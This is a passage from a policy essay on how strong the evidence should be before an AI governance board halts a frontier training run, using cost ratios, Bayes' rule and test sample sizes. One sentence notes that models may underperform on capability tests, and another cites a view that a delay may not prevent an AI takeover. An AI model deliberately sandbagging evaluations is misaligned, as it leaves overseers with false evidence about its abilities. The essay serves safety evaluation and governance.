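Drafters can estimate this damage in dollars from the future harm the agreement would prevent. Suppose the agreement will avert $10 billion of harm over its lifetime, and one false halt raises the chance of its collapse by two percentage points. This adds $200 million to F. If the halt itself costs $300 million and would, if needed, avert $5 billion of harm, the standard rises from 6% to 9.6%. M stays at $4.7 billion because a needed halt does not damage the agreement in this way.

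### How length changes the standard

Most parts of F grow as a halt gets longer, so a charter that sets one percentage for halts of every length will be wrong for most of them. Suppose each day of a halt costs the same amount, called one halt-day, and a missed crossing costs 1,000 halt-days.

| Length of halt | F, in halt-days | Halting probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 14 | 1.4% |
| 6 weeks | 42 | 4.0% |
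| 90 days | 90 | 8.3% |
| One year | 365 | 27% |

A board that puts the probability of a crossing at 10% should accept a 90-day halt and reject a one-year halt, if those are the only halts available. The table keeps M at 1,000, which assumes that, when a crossing has occurred, a longer halt averts enough extra harm to make up for its extra days. If a halt of any length averts the same 1,000 halt-days of harm, the standard stays at 1.4% for 14 days but rises to 36.5% for a year.

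The low figure for 14 days may also be misleading, because M can fall along with F. Two weeks may be too short to remedy anything, and if the project then resumes the same run with the same safeguards, the halt has only postponed the danger. Suppose that a full remedy would avert 1,014 halt-days of harm, and that a 14-day halt has a 5% chance of producing one and otherwise achieves nothing. The halt then averts about 51 halt-days of harm. Its standard is 14/51, or about 28%, so it needs as much evidence as the one-year halt in the table.

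Pausing can even add to the danger. Gan separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of having the existing ones in use. A pause removes the first risk while it lasts, but the second continues every month. If nobody does useful safety research during the pause, it only prolongs exposure to the second risk.

A short halt is most useful when the board can learn something from it and then extend it. F for an extension includes only the added days, because the days already lost can't be recovered. The next table assumes that if a crossing had occurred, resuming the run would still do harm equal to 1,000 halt-days at each stage.

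| Decision | Added days | Halting probability (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt for 14 days | 14 | 1.4% |
| Extend to 90 days | 76 | 7.1% |
| Extend to one year | 275 | 22% |

If the board's estimate stays at 10%, the project halts, extends the halt once and resumes after 90 days. If new tests raise the estimate to 30%, the project stays halted for the year. In practice the later standards should probably be higher still, because each extra month does more harm as the lead shrinks and staff leave, and because researchers will probably make the easiest safety improvements first.

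The first standard is slightly too low because some false halts will go on to the second stage. If one in ten does, the average false halt comes to 21.6 halt-days rather than 14, and the standard for starting a halt rises to 2.1%.

The schedule has a loophole. A board that wanted a one-year halt on weak evidence could order 26 two-week halts and apply the 1.4% standard to each. That would be justified only if every extra two weeks had a good chance of producing a remedy, which is hard to believe by the tenth halt. The charter should fix the length of each stage in advance and require whoever proposes an extension to explain what the project will do with the time.

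### When a false halt costs more than a missed crossing

F is larger than M whenever a halt costs more than half of the harm it would avert. This could happen in three situations.

A halt might let a less careful rival take the lead. This raises F and lowers M, because the rival benefits whether or not the halt was needed. If a halt costs $300 million and would avert $1 billion, the standard is 30%. If it also hands the lead to a rival whose carelessness does another $400 million of expected harm, the halt costs $700 million, M falls to $300 million and the standard rises to 70%. Amodei has a similar danger in mind when he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But the rival has to be close enough to overtake during the halt, and overtaking is unlikely in two weeks and quite possible in a year. Lifland limits the risk by making the pause he favours conditional. If negotiations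 failed and China was determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

The halt might also become permanent. Suppose that would be as bad as 50 years of halting, or 18,250 halt-days. With M still at 1,000, a 1% chance of permanence raises the F of a 14-day false halt from 14 to about 197 and the standard from 1.4% to 16%. A 5% chance raises the standard to 48%, and a slightly higher chance makes F larger than M. If a needed halt could become permanent too, M would fall and the standard would rise further. The dispute between Grace and wolajacy can therefore affect the standard more than any estimate of wasted computing. A fixed expiry date, which is easy to write into a charter, could also justify halting on much weaker evidence.

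Finally, the threshold might guard against modest harm. A charter could require a halt once a model can carry out a kind of fraud that banks already block most of the time. If the halt costs $300 million and would avert $400 million in harm, the board should be 75% sure of a crossing before halting. At a biological-weapons threshold, where the same halt might avert $5 billion in harm, the board need only be 6% sure. A charter with several capability thresholds therefore needs a separate percentage for each.

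## What a missed crossing costs, and the ratio of the two costs

A model that crosses the biological-weapons threshold leads to deaths only if someone who wants to kill gets access to it, follows its advice successfully and releases a pathogen that doctors cannot contain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) found that AI companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. A board that did the same would overestimate M, the net loss from a missed crossing.

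M is easier to estimate as a chain:

M = q × L × s − H

q is the probability that a missed crossing leads to harm that would not have happened anyway, L is the size of that harm, and s is the share of it that a halt would avert. Their product, D, is the harm averted by a halt. H is the cost of the halt.

Suppose that a missed crossing adds one percentage point to the chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The US Department of Transportation values one life at $14.2 million in its analyses for 2025, which makes L $1.42 trillion and the expected harm $14.2 billion. If a halt would avert 35% of that expected harm, D is about $5 billion. If the halt costs $300 million, M is about $4.7 billion and the halting probability is 6%.

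These inputs are illustrative, except for the value of a life, and an error in any of them would change the standard. If the added chance of an attack were 0.1% instead of 1%, D would fall to about $500 million and the standard would rise to 60%. Two members could therefore agree about a model's test results and still need different standards if they disagree about how easily a novice could buy the materials.

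### Putting a price on deaths

The department's figure is a "value of a statistical life", which economists derive from what people will give up for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

Officials choose whether and how to use such figures. In January 2026 the EPA announced that it would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). In the example above, L consists entirely of deaths, so a board that followed the EPA's new practice would set D to zero and never halt.

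*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies these valuations to AI catastrophe. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. In the paper's main scenario, AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best policy in this scenario is to spend 15.8% of national output a year for ten years on reducing the risk, even if people place no value on future generations. For comparison, Americans lost nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

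High stakes do not always justify spending, though. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, and in a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. Likewise, a halt that averts almost none of the harm is not worth its cost, however large L is.

### What a halt can avert

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project suggest that some delays would avert very little. Lifland gives estimates for Anthropic's two delays and for Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a stronger measure, a limit on the share of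 computing power that companies can spend on making AI more capable.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model in AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
| Wait 60–90 days before using each new model in AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 126 days to superintelligence with a 60-day wait |
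| Cap computing for capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself |

The waiting periods have a larger effect than the late pretraining run because they slow research itself, but researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also describes his estimates as medians with wide uncertainty.

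Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Larsen and Dean think that even a one-year delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

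Faster progress afterwards may also cancel some of the delay. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a common limit on how well models may predict text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that researchers could keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. Rivals could steal these algorithms, or companies could use them to catch up quickly once the limit ended. The three still support the limit, since extra time is valuable unless the faster progress later does more harm than the delay prevented.

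A weak halt can be a bad choice even when a crossing is certain. Suppose that postponing the danger by a year would avert 35% of the $14.2 billion in expected harm, and that shorter delays avert proportionally less. A six-week halt that postpones the danger by two and a half days then averts about $34 million. If the halt costs $300 million, M is negative and no evidence of a crossing can justify halting.

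These forecasts concern when the whole field will reach a certain level of ability. A board that halts after a crossing can also make its own model safer by protecting the weights from theft, removing dangerous knowledge or building better safeguards. The value of the halt then depends much more on whether these measures work than on how long it lasts. Suppose that adding them to the six-week halt raises its cost to $400 million but lets it avert 35% of the harm. The standard is then 8%. Drafters should therefore specify what the project must do during a halt before they calculate the standard for ordering one.

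### Three cost scenarios

The next table combines F and M for three capability thresholds. Each halt costs $300 million, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Phishing emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a missed crossing leads to harm (q) | 1% | 20% | 55% |
| Size of the harm (L) | $1.42 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Share a halt would avert (s) | 35% | 30% | 60% |
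| Loss from a false halt (F) | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Net loss from a missed crossing (M) | $4.7 billion | $300 million | $30 million |
| Cost ratio (F:M) | about 1:16 | 1:1 | 10:1 |
| Halting probability (p*) | 6% | 50% | 91% |

For biological weapons, a missed crossing is far worse than a false halt, so the board should halt training when the probability of a crossing reaches 6%. For cyberattacks, the two errors are equally bad, so preponderance of the evidence is the best standard. For phishing, a false halt is far worse than a missed crossing, so the board should require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

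The phishing result is sensitive to the share of harm the halt averts. If that share were 54% instead of 60%, D would be $297 million, less than the cost of the halt, and the project should never halt at this threshold. Drafters who arrive at such a high figure should look for a cheaper measure or raise the capability threshold.

### Uncertain costs

The board won't know F and M exactly, so it should average the possible values of each before calculating the standard. Suppose F is 1 and M is equally likely to be 5 or 500. The average M is 252.5, which gives a standard of 1/253.5, or 0.4%. Calculating a standard for each value of M (16.7% and 0.2%) and averaging those would give 8.4%, which is too high.

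The difference matters if the board puts the probability of a crossing at 5%. The expected loss is then 0.95 × 1, or 0.95, from halting and 0.05 × 252.5, or about 12.6, from continuing. A board that used the 8.4% standard would continue, and so accept an expected loss about 13 times as large. Averaging the standards gives both values of M equal influence, although the loss from a missed crossing is 100 times as large if M is 500 as it is if M is 5.

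The same caution applies to simulations. Across Jones's 10 million runs, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of output, but each run finds the best level for someone who already knows the inputs. The runs show how much that level varies. Someone who must choose one level without knowing the inputs should compare the expected results of each level.

The inputs to M can also be related, in which case multiplying their averages gives the wrong M. Suppose the board thinks a missed crossing is equally likely to add 0.1% to the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people or 1.9% to the chance of one that kills 190,000. The average probability is 1% and the average death toll is 100,000, as in the first example, so multiplying the averages gives 1,000 expected deaths. But the two cases have 10 and 3,610 expected deaths, an average of 1,810. Using 1,810 lowers the standard from 6% to 3.3%.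 The probability and death toll of an attack are probably related in this way, because a model that makes success more likely would also tend to make the weapon deadlier.

The worst case strongly affects the average cost, so the board has to examine how likely that case is. If the chance that M is 500 were 10% instead of 50%, the average M would be 54.5 and the standard would be 1.8%, more than four times as high. These probabilities should assume that a crossing has occurred, because M is the loss only in that case. Otherwise the board would count its doubt about the crossing twice.

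### Members who see different ratios

Suppose all five states put the probability of a crossing at 30% but disagree about the losses from a false halt and a missed crossing. Two think the losses are equal, two think the loss from a missed crossing is ten times as large, and one thinks it is 100 times as large. The table counts the loss from a false halt as 1.

| Cost ratio (F:M) | Members | Halting probability | Expected loss from halting | Expected loss from continuing | Vote |
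|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2 | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | Continue |
| 1:10 | 2 | 9.1% | 0.7 | 3 | Halt |
| 1:100 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.7 | 30 | Halt |

The board halts by three votes to two. More testing would change the result only if it moved the probability below 9.1%, and it would make the vote unanimous only if it moved the probability above 50% or below 1%.

The charter could set one standard for everyone, but averaging the members' ratios does not work. If F is fixed at 1, their average M is 24.4 and the standard is 3.9%, so the board halts training. If M is fixed at 1 instead, their average F is 0.442 and the standard is 30.7%, so the board lets training continue. The same opinions lead to opposite decisions because fixing F gives more weight to members who fear a missed crossing, and fixing M gives more weight to those who fear a false halt. The average is meaningful only if members estimate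 both costs in a common unit, such as dollars.

An average is also easy to manipulate, since one government can shift it a lot by exaggerating. The median, here the middle member's standard of 9.1%, is safer, and it gives the same result as a majority vote whenever the members agree on the probability.

Members should still find out why their ratios differ before they settle on the median. If one member thinks safeguards would stop 90% of attacks and another thinks 10%, evidence could bring them closer. But if a government cares more about its own industry than about foreign lives, no experiment will change its ratio. Ratios may also differ because, as Jones (2023) argues in *The A.I. Dilemma*, poorer people gain more from higher living standards and so may accept a greater risk of death to reach them.

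### When the possible loss has no limit

As M grows, F/(F + M) approaches zero. If a missed crossing could cause human extinction, and the loss includes everyone who might otherwise have lived, M may have no upper limit. Any suspicion of a crossing would then require a halt. Since no test can reduce the probability of a crossing to zero, the project could never train a model.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on longtermist reasoning, because it would justify preventing catastrophes even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention.

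Counting only people now alive limits M to about $114 quadrillion, at $14.2 million for each of eight billion lives. If a missed crossing had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a $300 million halt would avert 35% of that risk, the halting probability would still be less than one in a million. The valuation is also doubtful on this scale. People who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death do not have $14.2 million to avoid certain death, and a whole society does not have that much for each of its members.

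In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones measures the gains and losses from AI in the same unit, human welfare. In his model, a planner decides once whether to adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might immediately kill everyone. If W is welfare without AI and V is welfare with a safe AI, the planner should adopt it when the chance of extinction is below 1 − W/V. This is the same as the halting formula when a halt means giving up AI permanently, with V − W as the cost of a false halt (F) and W as the cost of a missed crossing (M).

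The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often assume that its value falls fast enough for welfare to have an upper limit. If the AI would bring 10% growth, the planner should reject it when the chance of extinction is above 4.9% under one version of this assumption, or above 1.9% under another. Infinite consumption would raise these cutoffs to only 7.1% and 2.6%. The cutoffs would be the standards of proof for a permanent halt if every missed crossing caused extinction. If only one in ten did, the standards for 10% growth would be 49% and 19%.

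If welfare has no upper limit, infinite consumption can make almost any risk acceptable, a result Jones finds unappealing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) likewise finds that a planner might refuse to develop transformative AI if some risk of extinction remained, but that unlimited welfare could reverse this result. A project may therefore have to continue if its possible gains are unlimited, or halt if its possible losses are.

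Even if the value of each life is limited, the total value of future lives can be unlimited if their number is. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the weight the planner gives the distant future approaches the weight given to the present, unless AI also helps people live longer. Drafters who want a standard above zero therefore have to decide how much weight to give future generations. They also have to account for the length of the halt, since a short halt sacrifices far less than giving up AI.

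#### Catastrophic risks from halting

Another reply is that halting might also lead to catastrophe. A careless rival could build the dangerous system first, or the world could lose an AI that would have stopped a pandemic. wolajacy goes further, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* gives some support to the idea that the benefits could be very large. If AI halved the death rate, the acceptable chance of extinction would rise from 4.9% to 29% in one case and from 1.9% to 26.5% in the other. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that slowing down could be dangerous because faster technological progress can bring safety sooner.

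Adding these risks to the formula changes what happens when losses become very large. Let C be the loss from a catastrophe. If a crossing has occurred, a halt lowers the probability of catastrophe by a. Whether or not one has occurred, the halt raises that probability by b through its own dangers. The board should halt when:

p × a × C > H + b × C

Dividing by aC gives:

p > H/(aC) + b/a

As C grows, H/(aC) shrinks towards zero and the standard approaches b/a. If a is 0.35%, the standard approaches 2.9% when b is 0.01% and 57% when b is 0.2%. So when both choices could lead to the same catastrophe, the board should choose the one that makes it less likely, however bad the catastrophe.

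This is a good answer to the claim that any suspicion must force a halt, but it makes the standard depend on two small probabilities that are hard to estimate. A state that wanted to keep training could claim that b was larger than a, in which case no evidence would justify halting. The board should require equally detailed support for both probabilities. If a member says that a halt would let a rival take over, the member should name the rival and explain how that rival would catch up during a halt of the proposed length.

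#### Fixed risk limits

Safety regulators often set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe instead of putting a price on it. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

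Suppose a charter used the two nuclear figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, as limits on the chance that continuing a run leads to a catastrophe. If 1% of missed crossings would lead to one, the project would halt when the probability of a crossing was above 1%. It would add affordable safeguards between 0.01% and 1%, and continue the run below 0.01%. These thresholds would be the same whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone.

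However, the nuclear figures are for the death of one person, so they are probably too lenient for an event that could kill millions. Regulators can allow for this by setting lower probability limits for deadlier events. But if the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the standard again approaches zero as the possible loss grows. To avoid this, drafters have to choose a point at which the limit stops falling.

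Koessler and colleagues recommend that such limits inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and companies might make theirs artificially low. Like Tribe, they see an advantage in setting the limit beforehand, because companies then cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk they find is acceptable.

A fixed limit also ignores F. It requires the same probability of a crossing for a two-week halt as for a permanent one, although a mistaken permanent halt would cost far more. It is therefore better suited to deciding when the project must add safeguards than when it must stop training.

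## From test results to the probability of a crossing

The halting probability p* is only useful if the board can estimate p, the probability that a crossing has occurred. A score of 80% on a set of laboratory-planning problems does not mean that the model is 80% likely to have reached the threshold. To estimate p from the score, the board needs to know how likely a crossing was before the test and how well the test separates models that have crossed the threshold from those that have not.

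### Bayes' rule and the evidence a halt requires

Bayes' rule combines these two inputs. It is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 5% probability of a crossing means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Statisticians call the odds before the test the prior odds and the odds after it the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

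The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if a crossing has occurred, divided by its probability if one has not. Suppose a test catches 80% of crossings and wrongly flags 10% of models below the threshold. A positive result is then eight times as likely after a crossing, so it raises the odds of a crossing from 1:19 to 8:19, or from a probability of 5% to about 30%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/90, or about 0.22, and lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.2%.

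In 1,000 such cases, 50 models have crossed the threshold, and a test that catches 80% of crossings flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 models that have not crossed it. So only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, have crossed the threshold, a much smaller share than many people expect.

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, adds the costs of error to Bayes' rule. His rule covers decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear plant or approve a drug. Applied to a halt, it is:

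likelihood ratio > (F/M) × prior odds against a crossing

This is the halting rule p > p* rearranged so that the new evidence stands alone on the left. With a 5% prior, the odds against a crossing are 19 to 1, and the test leads to these decisions:

| Cost ratio (F:M) | Likelihood ratio needed to halt | After a positive result (8) | After a negative result (0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 1.9 | Halt | Continue |
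| 1:1 | 19 | Continue | Continue |
| 1:100 | 0.19 | Halt | Halt |

At a cost ratio of 1:10, the decision to halt depends on the test result. At 1:1, even a positive result does not justify halting, because a crossing is still less likely than not. Halting is justified at 1:100 even after a negative result, because the remaining 1.2% probability of a crossing is slightly above the 1% standard.

Kaplow gives similar examples. If a sick patient would die without treatment, and treating a healthy one would do only a hundredth as much harm, a doctor should treat a patient with a 20% chance of being ill even if the test was uninformative. If the costs were reversed, so that stopping a harmless activity did a hundred times as much harm as allowing a harmful one, an activity that seemed 80% likely to be harmful should continue even after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. That evidence raises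 the probability of harm to about 98%, which is below the 99% that these costs require.

At a cost ratio of 1:10, members whose priors are between 1.2% and 31% should all vote the same way once they see the test result, even if they disagree on the prior. A positive result justifies halting for anyone whose prior was above 1.2%, and a negative result justifies continuing for anyone whose prior was below 31%. A member who started at 70%, because seven of the last ten models of this size had crossed the threshold, would still be at 34% after a negative result and should vote to halt.

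### Locating a disagreement about the evidence

In the imagined project, the evaluators put the probability of a crossing at 60% and the developers at 15% after seeing the same results. If both groups started at 5%, the evaluators must think the results are 28.5 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it hasn't, and the developers about 3.4 times. If they also agree that 90% of models past the threshold would do this well on the laboratory-planning problems, the evaluators must think that about 3% of models below it would do as well, and the developers about 27%. The developers' figure is higher because they think such models could have memorised published work.

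The project can measure that percentage by giving the same problems to models that biologists have already found to be of no practical use to novices. If 10% of those models do as well as the new one, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the probability of a crossing is 32%. The comparison models should be just below the threshold, because much weaker ones would fail the problems whether or not memorisation helps. The evaluators could also write new problems that resemble nothing in the training data.

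The two groups might instead have started from different priors, in which case more work on the test would not resolve their disagreement. Members should therefore write down their priors before they see the score. This also stops them from counting the score twice, once in a "prior" it has already influenced and again in the likelihood ratio.

A test result can be strong evidence that a model is dangerous even if few dangerous models would produce it, as long as far fewer safe models would. In one of Kaplow's examples, 1% of harmful acts and 0.1% of harmless acts lead to a certain piece of evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 10. If a developer objects that most models past the threshold would not have made a particular suggestion about a pathogen, the strength of the evidence still depends on how often models below the threshold would make it.

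### What a failure to find the ability shows

Evaluators can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed. Showing that it lacks one is harder, because the next attempt might work. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this as a statistical test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They ask when a model has succeeded in few enough of a given number of independent trials to conclude that its true success rate is below a set limit. They found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too little statistical power to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

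If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that it fails 299 times in a row is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. Evaluators therefore need about 299 independent trials without a success to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure. With only 100 trials, a model with a 1% success rate would still have a 37% chance of never succeeding. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Even a 1% success rate may be dangerous, since a user who can recognise a good plan and asks 299 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

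Trials are often not independent. Evaluators may write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that fails one version will tend to fail the others. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, about 1,000 of them provide as much information as 299 independent prompts, by Kaur's approximation. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, studies when results on some tasks can support a guarantee about a family of them.

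A project that tests for several abilities needs more trials for each. To be 95% confident that ten abilities are all below 1%, evaluators can allow a 0.5% chance of error for each ability instead of 5%, which takes 528 trials per ability. This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, makes it harder to declare a model safe, but it also makes it harder to raise an alarm when evaluators are trying to show that a model is dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that the correction can hide real risks in the second case, and recommends reporting results both with and without it.

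#### Confidence and the probability of a crossing

In the statement "95% confidence that the rate is below 1%", the remaining 5% is the chance of seeing no successes if the rate is 1%. A board could easily misread it as the probability of a crossing, which also depends on the prior and on the chance of seeing no successes if the model is below the threshold. The next table gives the probability of a crossing after 299 failures, assuming that models past the threshold succeed 1% of the time.

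| Success rate of models below the threshold | Prior of 5% | Prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 6.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.2% | 25% |

The confidence statement is the same in all four cases, but the probability of a crossing ranges from 0.3% to 25%. If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false halt, the board should halt only in the last case.

Eliciting a harmful answer can be evidence against a crossing. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so for 0.5%. In 520 prompts, the first would give about five harmful answers on average and the second between two and three. Getting exactly one therefore lowers the odds that the tested model is the more dangerous one by a factor of nearly seven. If models below the threshold could never produce a harmful answer, one genuine harmful answer would prove a crossing.

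#### How well the testers can find the ability

Running more trials cannot make up for a poor testing method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a model's minimum ability but not its maximum, and that failing to find an ability is not strong evidence that the model lacks it.

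Kaur is more optimistic, provided that evaluators know how often their method works. They can measure its catch rate on a model known to have the ability, but they also need its false-alarm rate on models that don't. Suppose a team of expert testers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds of danger fall by a factor of nine. If a second team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Many developers publish only how often their attacks succeed, which does not distinguish the two teams.

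A board can accept Barnett and Thiergart's point about maximum ability and still use Kaur's method, because the board needs only a probability of a crossing, not proof that the ability is absent. The method's main difficulty is finding a reference model similar enough to the new one. Models may also underperform on tests, which lowers the catch rate. If the catch rate in the first example were 40% instead of 80%, a negative result would lower the probability of a crossing from 5% to 3.4%, not to 1.2%. At a cost ratio of 1:50, the standard is about 2%, so the board would have to halt training after a negative result instead of letting it continue.

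The same reasoning applies to uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends making these studies large enough for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. If such a study has a 5% false-alarm rate, a negative result divides the odds of a crossing by 19. If the study had only a 50% chance of detecting the effect, a negative result would divide the odds by 1.9, though both studies could report "no significant difference". The paper therefore recommends that evaluators who find no effect test whether the true effect lies within limits set in advance.

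It justifies these demands by citing the high cost of overlooking a dangerous model. That cost is a good reason to run larger studies, but evaluators should not also raise their estimate of p to be cautious. The board already allows for the cost of a missed crossing when it sets p*, so a cautious estimate would count that cost twice.

### Uncertain probabilities

Even after careful testing, the board may be unsure what probability the evidence supports. It should then use the mean of the probabilities it considers possible, weighted by how credible it finds each one. The expected loss from continuing, p × M, is proportional to p, so the mean probability gives the mean loss.

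Page shows that a court can reach the wrong verdict if it adopts the more credible estimate instead of weighting both. In his drug case, where the standard is 30%, the plaintiff might argue that there is an 80% chance that the drug causes birth defects, and the manufacturer that the chance is 20%. Suppose the court finds the manufacturer's argument slightly more credible. Because it gives the plaintiff's argument nearly as much weight, its own probability should be about 45%, and it should find the manufacturer liable. If it adopted 20%, it would clear the manufacturer. Similarly, a board that gives 55% weight to the developers' estimate of 15% and 45% weight to the evaluators' estimate of 60% should use about 35%.

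The court could instead ask whether the probability is more likely than not to be above the standard. Page finds this test easier to understand, but it depends on the median, the value that the probability is equally likely to be above or below. The median equals the mean only if the court's uncertainty is symmetric or its asymmetries happen to cancel out. When the standard is close to zero and the court's uncertainty centres on it, the probabilities that the court considers possible can spread much further up than down. The mean therefore tends to be higher than the median, and a court that uses the median will be too lenient towards dangerous products. When the standard is close to 100%, the bias is reversed.

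### Combining a panel's estimates

The same problem arises when a board asks several experts. Suppose five experts put the probability of a crossing at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%. At a cost ratio of 1:10, the standard is 9.1%.

| Method | Combined probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 13.8% | Halt |
| Logarithmic pooling | 4.2% | Continue |
| Median | 2% | Continue |

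A majority vote, like the median, favors continuing, by four experts to one. If the average is right and a false halt costs $300 million, following the majority adds about $155 million to the expected loss.

The median is still a suitable way to combine members' cost ratios, because those ratios partly reflect what each government values. But the probability of a crossing is a question of fact, and a minority estimate may be correct. A charter can therefore use the median cost ratio to set the threshold p* in advance, and the mean of members' probability estimates as p for each model.

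*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes averaging and logarithmic pooling as by far the two most studied methods. For a yes-or-no question, logarithmic pooling means averaging the logarithms of the odds. This gives the experts at 1% more influence than plain averaging does, because on that scale 1% is much further from an even chance than 60% is. With either method, a board could also give more weight to experts whose past estimates were confirmed by later tests.

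*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows when each method is correct for two reports. Averaging is correct when the reports rest on alternative accounts, one of which is true, and the weights are the probabilities of those accounts. This roughly fits experts who have read the same results but disagree about whether the model memorised the answers. Logarithmic pooling is correct when, for example, the experts have independent evidence but each reports log-odds twice as large as that evidence justifies. A board would need some sign of such overconfidence before preferring the 4.2% in the table.

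Averaging experts' estimates is wrong when they have separate evidence and have interpreted it correctly. Suppose two experts both start at 5%, run independent tests and reach 30%. Their average is 30%, but each result has a likelihood ratio of about 8, so together they multiply the odds by about 64 and raise the probability to 77%. At 1:1, a board that averaged the two estimates would continue a run it should halt. If both tests were negative, the average would be 1.2% and the correct figure 0.3%, so at 1:100 the board would halt a run it should continue.

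Drafters who choose a low standard therefore have to take more care over how to combine reports. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two reports, averaging probabilities, logarithmic pooling and multiplying odds always agree on whether the result is above 50%, but can disagree at any other cut-off. In one simulation with independent evidence, averaging did no harm at a cut-off of 50% but increased avoidable costs by about 10% at a cut-off of 20%.

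Averaging probabilities is as open to manipulation as averaging cost ratios. If the other four estimates stayed the same, the fifth expert could force a halt by answering 37%. The board should ask anyone with an unusual estimate to explain it to the others, and then let everyone revise their figures. If the fifth expert has seen a test result that the others have not, the others may move towards 60%. If the estimate is based on a mistake, the fifth expert may move towards 2%.

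The answer options in a survey matter too. In early 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model was close to automating AI research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 0.1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen it. The survey could therefore inform a board with a standard of 50%, but it would be almost useless to one with a standard of 9.1%.

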